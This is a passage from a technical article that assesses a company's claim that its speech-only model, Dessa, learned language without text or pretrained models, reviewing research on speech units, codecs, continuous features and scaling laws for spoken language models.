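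The last row affects how to read comparisons between speech-only and speech-text models. Chou and colleagues started all their models from the same text model, a sensible way to isolate the effect of adding a text stream. But this gave even their "speech-only" model weights trained on text. If inherited weights help there as they did in TWIST, the study understates how far a model with no text at all would lag behind the speech-text models.

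### What Block's words exclude

Taken literally, Block's claims are stricter than any row in the table. "No text" excludes transcripts as targets and an inner monologue. "No pretrained models" excludes a text model's weights as well as HuBERT, Mimi and a ready-made vocoder, even though none of these three needs text. Block also says it used "nothing but human conversation", which excludes audiobooks and synthetic speech.

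Block's team may have trained its own encoder on speech first and the language model afterwards. Most people would accept that as "from scratch", although a researcher might call the encoder pretrained. "No pretrained models" might also refer only to the parts of the finished system. In that case, a network like WavLM could have served as a teacher during training. If the teacher was Whisper, the system would have learned something about written words from it.

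Block's wording also leaves open how the team chose its recordings. A company could sort audio with a speech recogniser and still truthfully say that its model learned only from sound. The team very likely used some automatic sorting, because a small team can't listen to a million hours of conversation. It is unknown whether the sorting software relied on transcripts.

It's unclear whether text entered during post-training, which Block doesn't mention. Block says Dessa "was trained only from human speech", which, read strictly, rules out using a text model to judge Dessa's replies. But developers often say "trained" when they mean "pretrained". Block could also have transcribed test conversations and kept whichever version of Dessa produced the most sensible ones, without contradicting anything on its page.

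Filtering, judging and choosing between versions provide too little information to have taught Dessa English. But they could have made it noticeably more coherent, and coherence is much of what Block's clips show.

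## Turning recorded sound into something a model can predict

Raw audio is a poor thing for a speech-only model to predict because each second contains 16,000 or 24,000 measurements, called samples. A model that predicts one sample at a time needs more than 5,000 steps to produce a word.

Kyutai tried this with a small language model of about 151 million parameters. The lab rounded each sample to one of 256 levels, treated the levels as tokens, and trained the model on 1,000 hours of audiobooks. The model could look back over 2,048 tokens, which is about 1,500 words of text but only 128 milliseconds of sound, less than the length of one word. Its output was babble in a voice that kept changing, with no intelligible words. Ten seconds of audio took half an hour to generate on one Nvidia H100 processor, 180 times too slow for conversation.

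Even with a longer memory, recordings of the same word would still vary, which Block sums up as "Speech never repeats". Words would also still make up very little of the signal. At 256 levels, a second of sound can take up to 128,000 bits, while the text of the three words spoken in it takes about 144. A model can therefore lower its penalty far more by learning the shapes of sound waves than by learning which word comes next.

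Developers have the model predict a shorter form of the sound. This can be a string of learned speech units, the codes of an audio codec, or a series of continuous measurements.

### GSLM and learned speech units

*On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) introduced Meta's GSLM, the pipeline that most later speech-only models follow. Its encoder turns sound into vectors (lists of numbers), a clustering step replaces each vector with a label, a language model predicts the next label, and a synthesiser turns labels back into sound.

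The Dessa team compared three ready-made encoders, all trained on audiobooks without transcripts. HuBERT gave the best results overall. During its training, parts of each recording are hidden, and the network has to predict which cluster of similar sounds each hidden slice belongs to. The clusters are first based on simple acoustic measurements, then in the next round on the network's own vectors. Predicting well requires some knowledge of which sounds follow which, so the vectors come to reflect speech sounds.

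The clustering method, k-means, places a chosen number of centres among the vectors. It moves each centre to the average of the vectors nearest to it, and repeats this until the centres settle. After that, any new vector gets the number of its nearest centre. Lakhotia and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200 centres. With HuBERT and 100 centres, one second of speech goes through these stages:

| Stage | One second of speech |
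|---|---|
| Recording | 16,000 samples, or 256,000 bits at 2 bytes each |
| HuBERT | 50 vectors of 768 numbers |
| k-means | 50 labels, each from 1 to 100 |
| Merging of repeats | Roughly 25 to 30 labels, or 168 bits |

HuBERT rearranges the sound so that k-means can discard most of it, though HuBERT's own output contains more numbers than the recording (38,400 against 16,000). The last step merges identical neighbouring labels, so 10 11 11 11 21 32 32 32 21 becomes 10 11 21 32 21. The count of 25 to 30 labels is an estimate from the bitrate, since a choice among 100 labels carries at most 6.6 bits.

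At 168 bits a second, the stream is nearly as compact as the same words in text. This is why Lakhotia and colleagues could use a standard text architecture for the language model. They trained it on 6,000 hours of audiobooks, in sequences of up to 3,072 units, or nearly two minutes of speech.

To turn the units back into sound, the researchers adapted Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech system, to take units as input instead of letters. They trained it on recordings of a single reader, so GSLM's output is in that reader's voice no matter who speaks the prompt.

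The units preserve the words well. In one test, Lakhotia and colleagues turned recordings into units and straight back into speech, without a language model, and asked people to write down what they heard. Listeners got 11% to 12% of the characters wrong with 200 HuBERT units, compared with 7% to 9% for the original recordings and 11% to 13% for an ordinary synthesiser reading the correct text.

The units probably preserve stress much less well. Merging repeats removes the length of each sound, which is one of the main signs of stress, and 100 or 200 labels can encode little about pitch. Block's test sentence would therefore produce nearly the same units whether the speaker stressed "she" or "stole", and the synthesiser would have to generate an intonation without that information. GSLM very likely shares this weakness with a cascade, even though it never uses text.

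### Four tests for units and models

More units always made the rebuilt speech clearer, but didn't always help the language model. Researchers measure this with four tests, one for the units and three for the model that predicts them. Guessing gets half the answers right on each test.

ABX tests whether a representation separates speech sounds. It uses three recordings, for example A of "bat", B of "bet", and X of another "bat". With d as the distance between two representations, the test succeeds if:

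d(X, A) < d(X, B)

The ABX error is the share of triples that fail. In the harder version, X comes from a different speaker than A and B, so a representation that mostly encodes the speaker's voice will do badly.

The word test from the previous section is called sWUGGY, and "brick" and "blick" are a typical pair. The model scores each recording as the average log probability of its T units:

score = (1/T) × Σ log₂ p(uₜ | u₁, …, uₜ₋₁)

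Without the division by T, a longer recording would nearly always score worse. The test uses pairs of recordings in which individual sounds and two-sound sequences are equally common, so a model can't pass just by spotting an odd combination.

sBLIMP tests grammar with pairs such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat". Spoken StoryCloze pairs a sensible story ending with a wrong one. In its easier "Topic" version, the wrong ending comes from an unrelated story, so the model only has to detect a change of topic.

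A model can pass all of these tests without being able to hold a conversation, because it only has to rank two recordings. sWUGGY also uses synthesised speech, so it lacks the mumbling and background noise of real talk.

On sWUGGY, the GSLM model with 100 HuBERT units gave the real word a higher probability than the made-up one 68.7% of the time. With 200 units the figure fell to 63.5%, although the rebuilt speech was clearer. On sBLIMP, which tests grammar, the model scored 57.1% with 100 units and 53.0% with 200. A comparison model trained on automatic transcripts of the speech scored 96.9% on sWUGGY and 71.0% on sBLIMP.

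Lakhotia and colleagues also ran k-means directly on measurements of the sound's frequencies, with no learned encoder. This produced 200 units that carried 374 bits a second, over twice as many as the 100 HuBERT units, but the word score stayed at about 50%. The extra bits encoded the voice and the recording conditions, and a model that had to predict them learned no words.

The speech GSLM generated sounded like English but made little sense. One transcript contains "a curiosity and impetuosity of the world a war soon acquired". When the researchers restricted the model to its most likely choices, it kept repeating phrases such as "the property". Another sample garbled the copyright notice that opens LibriVox audiobooks, which evidently appeared many times in the model's training data.

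Listeners rated grammar and meaning from 1 to 5, giving the version with 200 HuBERT units 4.01 and real sentences 4.02, with a margin of error of about 0.3. But a text model predicted transcripts of the generated speech less well than real text, with perplexities of 289 and 155 at a matched level of variety. The listeners' ratings probably show how much nonsense people will accept in a short clip with good pronunciation.

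### SpidR

*SpidR* (Poli, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of this pipeline but replaces the encoder. SpidR learns in one continuous run, whereas HuBERT's developers had to stop, recluster the vectors and start another round of training.

Like HuBERT, SpidR starts by representing each 1/50-second slice of sound as a vector of 768 numbers. A program then hides parts of the recording. Each slice has an 8% chance of starting a hidden stretch of ten slices, or a fifth of a second. The stretches can overlap, and roughly half of a typical recording ends up hidden.

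Two networks of the same design process the recording. The student receives a version with gaps, and the teacher receives the whole recording. Each network has twelve layers, and each of the last eight has a codebook with 256 entries. At every hidden slice, the program finds the codebook entry nearest to the teacher's vector and uses its number as the label. The student has to predict that label from the surrounding sound, with the same logarithmic penalty for errors as a language model that predicts the next token.

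The labels are only useful if the teacher improves, but nobody trains the teacher directly. After each step, the program shifts the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's:

teacher ← β × teacher + (1 − β) × student

β starts at 0.999 and rises towards 1, so the teacher is a slow-moving average of past students. Researchers call this self-distillation. The codebooks move as well. Each entry drifts towards the average of the teacher's vectors that have recently fallen nearest to it. This is online clustering, and it does the job of k-means while training goes on.

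A system that generates its own labels can end up giving every sound the same label, which the student would predict perfectly without learning anything. An earlier model, DinoSR, tended to collapse this way, especially in its last layers. DinoSR's student had to predict the labels of all eight teacher layers from its final layer. In SpidR, each student layer predicts the labels of the matching teacher layer, and the codebooks stayed in wide use throughout training.

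Poli and colleagues compared encoders by training the same 125-million-parameter language model on 6,000 hours of audiobooks, with 256 units from each encoder. All the encoders had learned from the same 960 hours of speech. The word scores below cover only words that occur in those 960 hours.

| Encoder and units | ABX error | Words | Grammar | Story topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, k-means | 9.3% | 68.5% | 53.3% | 66.0% |
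| HuBERT, k-means | 7.3% | 73.7% | 55.6% | 68.8% |
| WavLM Base, k-means | 7.0% | 79.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| DinoSR, own codebook | 7.9% | 64.6% | 57.0% | 69.4% |
| SpidR, own codebook | 6.3% | 80.0% | 58.1% | 70.1% |
| SpidR, k-means | 7.2% | 82.5% | 59.5% | 70.5% |

SpidR improves on HuBERT by nearly nine points on words, but only four on grammar and two on stories. Better units help most with the task closest to the sounds. Across models and layers, Poli and colleagues found that a lower ABX error usually goes with better language scores. Their best result is an exception, since SpidR's k-means units have a higher ABX error than its codebook units but give a better language model.

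SpidR scored lower on grammar than HuBERT with Spin, an add-on that trains an encoder to give the same labels when the speaker's voice changes. HuBERT reached 62.6% with Spin and 200 units, compared with SpidR's 58.7%.

Training SpidR took 23 hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors, or about 370 processor-hours, compared with nearly 2,000 for HuBERT. Much of this reduction comes from better software. When Poli and colleagues rewrote DinoSR in their new code, it also trained in 23 hours, while the original had taken 180 hours on older processors. A small lab could easily do this much computing to train its own encoder on its own recordings, so the computing required doesn't make Block's claim to have used no pretrained models far-fetched.

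The results also cast some doubt on borrowing an encoder from a speech recogniser, as Apple did with Whisper for its largest model. On clean recordings with a change of speaker, a small version of Whisper had an ABX error of 8.3%, compared with 3.7% for SpidR. Whisper can transcribe words, so it must contain the information needed to tell them apart, but that information seems harder to get at in its vectors than in SpidR's.

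Poli and colleagues tested SpidR only on English audiobooks and didn't build a synthesiser for it. They say their current approach can't preserve the speaker's voice and the acoustic detail. On their own, units of this kind would suit Block's clips badly, because Dessa laughs, gasps and gets louder on request in them.

### Codecs and residual codes

A codec is trained to rebuild the recording, so it keeps the voice. Its encoder compresses the sound into a few vectors, a rounding step replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, and its decoder approximately reconstructs the original from those entries.

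The rounding makes the encoder hard to train, because a tiny change in its weights usually leaves the nearest entry the same and so doesn't show which direction would improve the result. Developers work around this by treating the rounding error as if it didn't depend on the weights. This works reasonably well if the vectors stay close to the codebook entries, and an extra penalty keeps them there.

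One codebook is rarely enough for good sound, and a codebook with a million entries would be impractical. Residual codes solve this in the way that digits do for numbers. To write down 73.4, one can first pick the nearest multiple of ten, 70, which leaves 3.4. The nearest whole number to that is 3, which leaves 0.4 for the next digit. A codec does the same with vectors. The first codebook gives a rough match, the second describes the error that remains, and the third describes the error left by the second. With L codebooks of N entries each:

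possible combinations = N^L

stored entries = N × L

Two codebooks of 1,024 entries thus give over a million combinations from 2,048 stored entries.

Kyutai built a simple codec of this sort and repeated its earlier experiment. The codec produced 125 vectors a second with eight codes each, so the language model had to predict 1,000 codes a second instead of 16,000 samples. With the same architecture and ten times as much speech, the model held a steady voice most of the time and had the intonation of someone reading a book, but the words were still unintelligible.

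GSLM had the opposite result, with recognisable words in another speaker's voice. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 2,048 codes cover only two seconds in Kyutai's experiment, and Kyutai kept the codec crude on purpose. The difference is still understandable, because a codec is trained to make the rebuilt sound closer to the original, and the difference between "bat" and "bet" counts no more than an equally large difference in background noise.

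Kyutai's more advanced codec, Mimi, combines the two approaches. It produces 12.5 frames a second, each with eight codes from codebooks of 2,048 entries, for a total of 1,100 bits a second. Kyutai trained only the first code in each frame to match WavLM's output, and the other seven encode the rest of the sound. Poli and colleagues explain that without this guidance, the codes would capture only local acoustic detail.

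The first code takes up 137.5 bits a second, close to GSLM's 168, and the remaining seven take up about 960. By this rough measure, Mimi uses one-eighth of its capacity for what somebody said and seven-eighths for how it sounded. Developers often call the first kind of code a "semantic token", but as Chou and colleagues point out, such tokens mainly carry phonetic information. They help a model tell "code" from "coat" but don't contain the meaning of either word.

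Because each frame has several codes, the designer of the language model must choose how to predict them. If the model predicts them one after another, Mimi's 12.5 frames a second become 100 steps a second, and a laptop of the kind Block names could run a model only an eighth as large. If the model predicts all eight at once, it picks each code without knowing the others, so the codes can clash. Kyutai found no agreed solution as of 2025. Moshi uses a large network once per frame and a much smaller one to fill in the individual codes.

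### Continuous features

The third option, which Ramapuram and colleagues use in Apple's models, replaces codebooks with a fixed formula called log-mel filterbanks. Every 12.5 milliseconds, a program takes a 50-millisecond window of sound and measures the energy in 80 frequency bands, which are narrower at low frequencies, roughly as in human hearing. It then takes the logarithm of each value. This produces 80 frames a second, each with 80 numbers.

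These numbers retain the voice, pitch, loudness and timing. They lose the exact alignment of the sound waves, which the vocoder must fill in when it rebuilds the recording. Ramapuram and colleagues chose this form because learned codes can add their own distortions and tie the model to one decoder. But it makes the sequences long, with about 20 frames for every text token in the same speech.

Prediction also becomes harder. A model can list a probability for each of 100 speech units, but not for every combination of 80 numbers that can each take any value. A model that gives a single guess instead tends to produce an average of the possible sounds. If the next word is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", the average is a blurred sound that resembles neither.

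Apple's models use diffusion to avoid the blur. They begin with random noise and remove it step by step until speech remains, and a different starting noise leads to a different continuation. In Apple's main experiments, the model receives ten seconds of speech and generates the next thirty as a block. Live conversation would have to work differently, because the other person may interrupt at any moment. Computing exact probabilities in such a model also takes a great deal of computation, so researchers can't easily run sWUGGY or sBLIMP on it and compare the scores with SpidR's.

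Other developers predict continuous vectors one frame at a time. In *Continuous Audio Language Models* (2025), a large network summarises the sound so far at each step, and a small one uses the summary to generate the next frame. In experiments on speech and music, this gave better sound than discrete codes with less computation. The project also released a text-to-speech model with 100 million parameters that runs faster than real time on a laptop's CPU.

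Continuous frames can also be long. The codec described on the developer page *hertz dev* produces eight vectors of 32 numbers each per second, at about 1,000 bits a second. *Generative Spoken Language Model based on continuous word-sized audio tokens* (2023) uses even longer pieces of 200 milliseconds, or five a second. Its model produces speech of the same quality as one with ordinary speech units, using a fifth of the memory.

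Discrete units can also cover longer stretches of sound. *Spoken Language Modeling with Duration-Penalized Self-Supervised Units* (2025) describes a method with an adjustable setting that favours keeping the same label over changing it often. Longer units let a model use more of the preceding audio with the same memory, but they also delay a live reply, because the encoder has to wait for each unit to end.

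Chou and colleagues combine discrete and continuous output. Their model first predicts Mimi's first-level codes for the next four frames, then generates a continuous vector that supplies the voice and other detail. This lets the model assign a probability to each possible first-level code without having to represent the voice with entries from a codebook.

This is how the main forms compare:

| Form | Input, samples a second | Output each second | Keeps | Mostly loses |
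|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded samples | 16,000 | 16,000 levels | Nearly everything | Very faint detail |
| HuBERT units, repeats merged | 16,000 | About 25 to 30 labels | Speech sounds | Voice, pitch, length |
| Mimi codes | 24,000 | 12.5 frames of 8 codes | Speech sounds, voice, pitch | Fine acoustic detail |
| Log-mel features | 24,000 | 80 frames of 80 numbers | Speech sounds, voice, pitch | Alignment of the waves |
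| hertz-dev vectors | 16,000 | 8 frames of 32 numbers | Speech sounds, voice, pitch | Fine acoustic detail |

A developer could use any of these forms without text, so Block's claims don't reveal which one Dessa uses. But Dessa's behaviour in the clips makes it unlikely that it relies on phonetic units alone.

### The Dessa team's earlier papers

Members of Block's team had worked on learned codes for pictures before. *NWT* (Mama, Tyndel and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that generates a video of a person speaking from a recording of their speech. Four of the paper's five authors, including Ragavan Thurairatnam, are on the Dessa team. They were then at Cash App Labs in Toronto, and trained the model on 33.4 hours of the comedian John Oliver's television show.

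NWT has two stages, like a codec with a language model on top. The first stage compresses each video frame to a 16 by 14 grid of codes, which the team named Memcodes. Each Memcode replaces about 768 pixel values with 24 bits. It consists of several choices made in parallel from one small codebook, whereas each residual code depends on the one before. The number of combinations grows as it does with residual codes, so two choices from 46 entries give 46², or 2,116.

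The second stage predicts the Memcodes from mel spectrograms of the sound, which are similar to Apple's log-mel features. Like the designers of codec-based speech models, the team had to choose between predicting a whole frame at once and predicting one Memcode after another. Predicting whole frames was fast enough for real time, but viewers preferred the slower method. They rated its overall naturalness at 2.8 out of 5, against 4.8 for real footage. Mama and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to Oliver's hands, whose movements are only loosely related to the sound of his voice.

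A year later, three members of the Dessa team, Hazami, Mama and Thurairatnam (2022), turned to still images in *Efficient-VDVAE*. They modified the Very Deep VAE, an existing image model that compresses a picture into continuous values at several levels of detail. Their changes made training up to 2.6 times faster and cut its memory use by a factor of up to 20, while matching or improving on the original's results in nearly every comparison. They also found that about 3% of the compressed values hold most of the information in an image.

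Neither paper deals with generating speech. *NWT* lists audio as future work, and Block has not said whether anything from either project went into Dessa.

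## Learning words, grammar and coherent talk from sound

Speech units and codec frames give a model something to predict, but they don't mark where words begin and end. The model can find these boundaries because sounds within a word predict one another better than sounds on either side of a boundary. In 1996 the psychologists Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport showed that babies can use this cue. They played eight-month-olds two minutes of unbroken synthetic speech, made of four invented three-syllable words in random order. Within a word, each syllable always led to the same next syllable. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, each with a probability of about one third. Nothing else marked the boundaries, yet the babies afterwards reacted differently to the words than to syllable sequences that straddled two of them.

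A language model's penalty is 0 bits for a syllable inside one of these words and log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, for a syllable that starts a new word. A model can reach those values only if its weights encode which syllables belong together, which amounts to a list of the words.

Grammar rules, such as the one that puts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", lower the penalty in the same way over longer distances.

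### Why the signal is weak

The reward for learning such a rule is small compared with everything else a speech model has to predict. Suppose a model gives the correct verb form a probability of 0.5 before it has learned the rule and 0.9 afterwards. The saving is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.85 bits, whether the model works with text or sound. The rest of the penalty for a ten-word sentence varies enormously:

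| What the model predicts | Steps per word | Penalty per word | Share saved by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 1.3 | 7 bits | 1.2% |
| TWIST's speech units | 6 | 15 bits | 0.6% |
| All of Mimi's codes | 33 | Up to 367 bits | 0.02% or more |

These are rough calculations from the perplexities and bitrates given earlier, which come from different recordings. The figure for Mimi is the most its codes can hold, so a trained model would need fewer bits. But the order of the rows is not in doubt.

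A speech model therefore first learns how voices and rooms sound, then which sounds tend to follow each other, and much later that a plural subject takes a plural verb. The unpredictable part of the signal also adds random variation to every weight update, so the model needs more examples to learn a small regularity.

Ramapuram and colleagues add that speech has no counterpart to Wikipedia, a large body of carefully edited text that is dense with meaning. A speech-only model has to learn from audio in which meaning is spread more thinly, and the recordings often contain little worth learning.

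### AudioLM separates content from voice

One remedy is for the model to generate the words before the voice. Zalán Borsos and colleagues at Google did this in 2022 with AudioLM, which uses two kinds of code for the same recording. An encoder trained on speech without transcripts produces 25 content codes a second, and a codec produces 600 acoustic codes a second. Each code is one of 1,024 entries, or 10 bits, so the content codes take up 250 bits a second and the acoustic codes take up 6,000.

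AudioLM generates speech in three steps, each with its own network. The first network continues the content codes, with no acoustic codes in its input. The second generates the coarse acoustic codes, guided by the content codes, and the third adds the fine acoustic detail. The network that has to learn words and grammar therefore works on only 4% of the bits. When Borsos and colleagues kept a recording's content codes and generated new acoustic codes for them, the words mostly stayed the same and the voice changed, which is good evidence that the two kinds of code separate words from voice.

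AudioLM learned from 60,000 hours of English audiobooks. Given three seconds of a real reader, it continued in the same voice for another seven. Listeners asked to tell these clips from real recordings were right 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. The continuations could still drift in meaning, but seven seconds is about twenty words, which leaves little room for that.

Later systems keep a version of this split. *hertz dev* describes a model of two-channel conversation. Its developers first trained a 15-bit code to contain phonetics, because this helped steer the model towards grammatical speech. At eight codes a second, the code carries 120 bits a second, close to the 137.5 of Mimi's first-level codes. The developers also trained the language model both with and without a text model's weights, and found that it learned language effectively either way. This makes it more plausible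 that Block could do without a text model, but it doesn't show how well such a model talks.

### How fast language improves with computing power

If speech-only models learn language slowly, they may just need more data and larger networks. Researchers study this with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to many small training runs and then use to predict larger ones. The usual form is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

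L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training positions. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The values of E, A, B, α and β come from the fit.

In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), Santiago Cuervo and Ricard Marxer used this form to estimate how much computing a speech-only model would need to match the English of a large text model. They found that the loss closely tracks scores on tests of grammar and story endings in both speech and text models, so forecasting the loss also forecasts linguistic skill. Skill grew with computing up to three orders of magnitude more slowly in speech models than in text models, which means roughly that a speech model can need up to a thousand times as much extra computing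 for the same gain.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If a speech model needed a thousand times as many to reach the same level, Block's single rack would have to run for about 140 years. This estimate treats Cuervo and Marxer's worst case as a fixed multiple, which it isn't, but it shows that if the worst case held, nobody could reach GPT-3's command of English on one rack with the methods of 2024.

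Cuervo and Marxer's estimate may be too pessimistic. Ramapuram and colleagues point out that the pair used the same training settings, such as the learning rate, at every scale. Larger models usually need different settings, so the larger runs probably did worse than they could have, which would make the curve look flatter than it should.

### Apple's scaling study

Ramapuram and colleagues adjusted these settings to the size of each model. They also wanted to find out whether the slow progress came from splitting speech into discrete units, so their models work on continuous log-mel frames and generate speech by diffusion.

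In training, a program takes a 30-second stretch of speech and mixes it with random noise:

noisy frames = √a × speech + √(1 − a) × noise

The value of a ranges from nearly 1, which leaves the speech almost clean, to nearly 0. The network receives the noisy frames and the preceding ten seconds of clean speech, and must estimate how much of the mixture is speech and how much is noise. The context and the continuation pass through the network in separate streams with separate weights, and exchange information only through attention. The penalty is a squared error rather than a number of bits, so it can't be compared with a text model's loss.

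When the finished model generates speech, it exaggerates the influence of the context:

output = without context + w × (with context − without context)

In the "without context" case, the model gets silence instead of the ten seconds. With w = 1, the formula has no effect and the samples were poor, so Ramapuram and colleagues used w = 2 and w = 4.

They trained models with between 0.6 million and 11.5 billion parameters, at ten computing budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations, on their 7 million hours of English conversation. The usual formula fitted badly, so they added an exponent γ:

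L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

The best fit had E = 0.0055, A = 0.0638, B = 29.7667, α = 0.3995, β = 0.5644 and γ = 0.7051.

At 10²¹ operations, the best balance is 245 frames of speech for every parameter. That gives a model of about 825 million parameters and 202 billion frames, or 700,000 hours. Putting these values into the formula:

A/N^α = 0.0638 ÷ 3,650 ≈ 0.0000175

B/D^β = 29.7667 ÷ 2,400,000 ≈ 0.0000124

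L = 0.0055 + (0.0000299)^0.7051 ≈ 0.0055 + 0.0006 = 0.0061

This agrees with the loss they measured, only 0.0006 of which lies above the floor E. With the best choice of N and D, that excess shrinks in proportion to C^−0.165, where C is the number of operations, so halving it takes about 67 times as much computing.

Ramapuram and colleagues found that as the budget grows, the loss depends less on the exact balance between model size and data, so a developer can choose a smaller model that runs faster. They illustrate this by counting every combination within 0.001 of the best loss as equally good. That allowance is generous, because by their own formula the best loss fell by only about 0.0014 over the thousandfold range of budgets.

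The trend still matters for a model that has to fit on a laptop. For 10 million hours of speech at 80 frames a second, the formula gives a best size of about 35 billion parameters, with a loss of 0.0057. It predicts a loss of 0.0058 for a model with 7 billion parameters. Both predictions extrapolate well beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, but they suggest that Dessa's size may not have limited its performance much.

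### Measuring language by its sounds

Models with similar loss could differ greatly in language ability, so Ramapuram and colleagues needed to measure it directly. They judged that transcribing the output would be unreliable, because current speech-only models talk at about the level of a three- or four-year-old, and such speech is hard to transcribe automatically.

Their measure uses phonemes, the basic sounds that distinguish words, such as the "b" and "p" of "bat" and "pat". A program identifies the phonemes in real and generated speech, and counts how often each run of one to five phonemes occurs. If p is the resulting distribution for generated speech, r the one for real speech and m the average of the two, the phoneme divergence is:

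divergence = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(r ‖ m)

KL(p ‖ m) is the average of log(p/m) over the runs in the generated speech, and measures how far p is from m. Suppose there were only two possible runs, and real speech used them equally often while the model used one 90% of the time. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence would be about 0.15. It would be 0 if the two distributions matched and 1 if they had no runs in common.

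Five phonemes cover a longish word or two short ones, so a model can score well with real words in plausible short combinations, even if its sentences make no sense. The measure tests vocabulary somewhat and grammar a little, but it barely tests whether a speaker stays on topic.

The divergence improved steadily with computing, as the loss did. To predict it, Ramapuram and colleagues passed the loss L through an S-shaped curve:

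score = ℓ + (h − ℓ) / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀)))

Here ℓ and h are the lowest and highest possible scores, L₀ is the midpoint, and k is the steepness. For sequences of five phonemes, the formula predicted the results of separate test runs to within about 1%.

Ramapuram and colleagues also used programs that predict how listeners would rate a recording. Ratings of sound quality didn't follow a scaling law, because even small models came close to real recordings. Ratings of how enjoyable and understandable the content was did keep rising with more computing. But when the researchers extended the curves fitted to these ratings, the scores levelled off below the range of real speech, however much computing they assumed. They caution that this result depends on having chosen the right curve.

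The study's most useful result for anyone listening to Dessa is probably that a speech-only model learns to produce a natural voice long before it learns to talk coherently. A natural voice is very weak evidence that a model has learned much language.

### Sixteen billion parameters

Ramapuram and colleagues then built a much larger model, with 16 billion parameters, to see whether scale would produce coherent speech. They trained it on tens of millions of hours of unfiltered conversation in many languages, gave it five minutes of context instead of ten seconds, and had it generate a minute at a time. It also had Whisper's encoder, a kind of help that Block says Dessa did not have.

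| Measure, at w = 2 | Best run in the scaling study | 16-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0061 | 0.0047 |
| Phoneme divergence | 0.225 | 0.181 |
| Enjoyable content | 4.58 | 4.72 |
| Understandable content | 5.11 | 5.48 |
| Production quality | 5.69 | 5.93 |

The large model produced emotional, expressive conversations between several speakers in several languages, and its words came closer to real usage. But it could not stay coherent for long.

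Ramapuram and colleagues conclude that scaling speech-only models further is impractical with present computing budgets and available speech. They see three alternatives: a new way of representing speech, a new modelling method, or text. They studied only pretraining, but add that there is no evidence that post-training can give basic coherence to a model that lacks it.

This is a serious obstacle for Block's claim. Apple's data were conversational and at least as plentiful as most estimates of Dessa's, and Apple has ample computing power. But the result may not be final, because the large model's loss fell below 0.0055, which the formula had given as the lowest possible value. That limit therefore came from the smaller models' design, with its ten-second context and plain log-mel input, rather than from speech itself, and a better design could lower it again.

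Diffusion in large blocks may also be a poor way to learn conversation, because a model that generates a minute of audio at once has to produce both speakers' parts without getting any replies. None of Apple's experiments tested a model in conversation with a person.

### What a stream of text adds

The scaling studies show that speech-only models improve slowly, but they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the lack of text. In September 2026, Chou and colleagues isolated the effect of text by training speech-only, speech-text and text-only models on the same material. Since all the models started from the same text model, the experiment shows only what text adds *during* training on speech.

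The speech-only and speech-text models each have 456 million parameters and the same targets for sound. The speech-text model also writes an inner monologue that runs two frames, or 0.16 seconds, ahead of its speech. The text-only model learns from transcripts.

Chou and colleagues used three training sets of about 9,000 to 10,000 hours: varied recordings from the internet, audiobooks, and sentences from the web read out by a synthesiser. They gave each model about the first three seconds of 1,500 recordings and collected five continuations of each. They then used a text model with 7 billion parameters to measure the perplexity of the transcripts.

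| Training data | Source of the prompts | Text-only | Speech-text | Speech-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet recordings | Internet recordings | 30.2 | 53.0 | 186.5 |
| Synthesised web text | Synthesised web text | 31.4 | 48.3 | 230.4 |
| Audiobooks | Synthesised web text | 58.7 | 92.1 | 223.8 |

When the scores are converted to bits, the text stream closes between two-thirds and four-fifths of the gap between the speech-only and text-only models. Scoring with four other text models gave nearly the same ranking, so the result doesn't depend on a single scoring model.

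Perplexity is an imperfect measure of how much sense speech makes. A model that says bland, common things gets a low perplexity, which counts as good, and a speech recogniser can turn slurred speech into tidier words than the model produced. But these effects are too small to explain threefold or fourfold differences.

Using text hardly changed the small-scale sound patterns. For internet recordings, the divergence for runs of five phonemes was 0.51 without text and 0.50 with it. By that measure, the speech-only model had learned how English sounds about as well as the model that used text, and its weakness was in putting words together.

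With text, similarity to the prompt's voice fell from 0.47 to 0.41, and predicted sound quality fell from 3.19 to 3.07 out of 5. Chou and colleagues suggest that a model with a second task has less capacity left for acoustic detail. Emotion scores improved, but the program that produces them may also respond to wording, so a more sensible sentence could score better without sounding more emotional.

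The speech-text model's written stream became coherent early, and its speech then caught up. The speech-only model improved more slowly and levelled off at a much higher perplexity. This fits the idea that text gives the model a plan in which each word takes one or two steps, while the speech-only model has to plan and pronounce at the same time.

More data helped the speech-only model. When Chou and colleagues increased the internet recordings from 10,000 to 45,000 hours and trained for longer, its perplexity fell from 182 to 149, while the speech-text model's fell only from 52.7 to 51.6. If the speech-only model kept improving at that rate with each doubling of the data, it would need about 120 million hours to match the speech-text model.

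But another speech-only model did catch up, with a tiny fraction of that. Llama-Mimi, which other researchers built by training Meta's Llama text model on Mimi codes, reached 52.6 with 7.5 billion parameters and 240,000 hours, about 16 times the parameters and 24 times the data of the small speech-text model. A smaller Llama-Mimi, with just under a billion parameters and the same 240,000 hours, scored 86.5, so size made a large difference.

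This result favours Block. Dessa probably learned from at least five times as many hours as Llama-Mimi, but Llama-Mimi started from a text model, which in TWIST helped about as much as training on ten times as much speech. If the same ratio held here, a model that started from random weights would need 2.4 million hours to match Llama-Mimi, which is inside the range estimated for Dessa. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds at this scale, and starting from a 7.5-billion-parameter text model may help much more than starting from TWIST's smaller one. But a speech-only model that continues a three-second prompt sensibly for a sentence or two would not contradict the research, because Apple's model failed at the harder task of staying coherent for a long time.

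### What Dessa's clips show about its language

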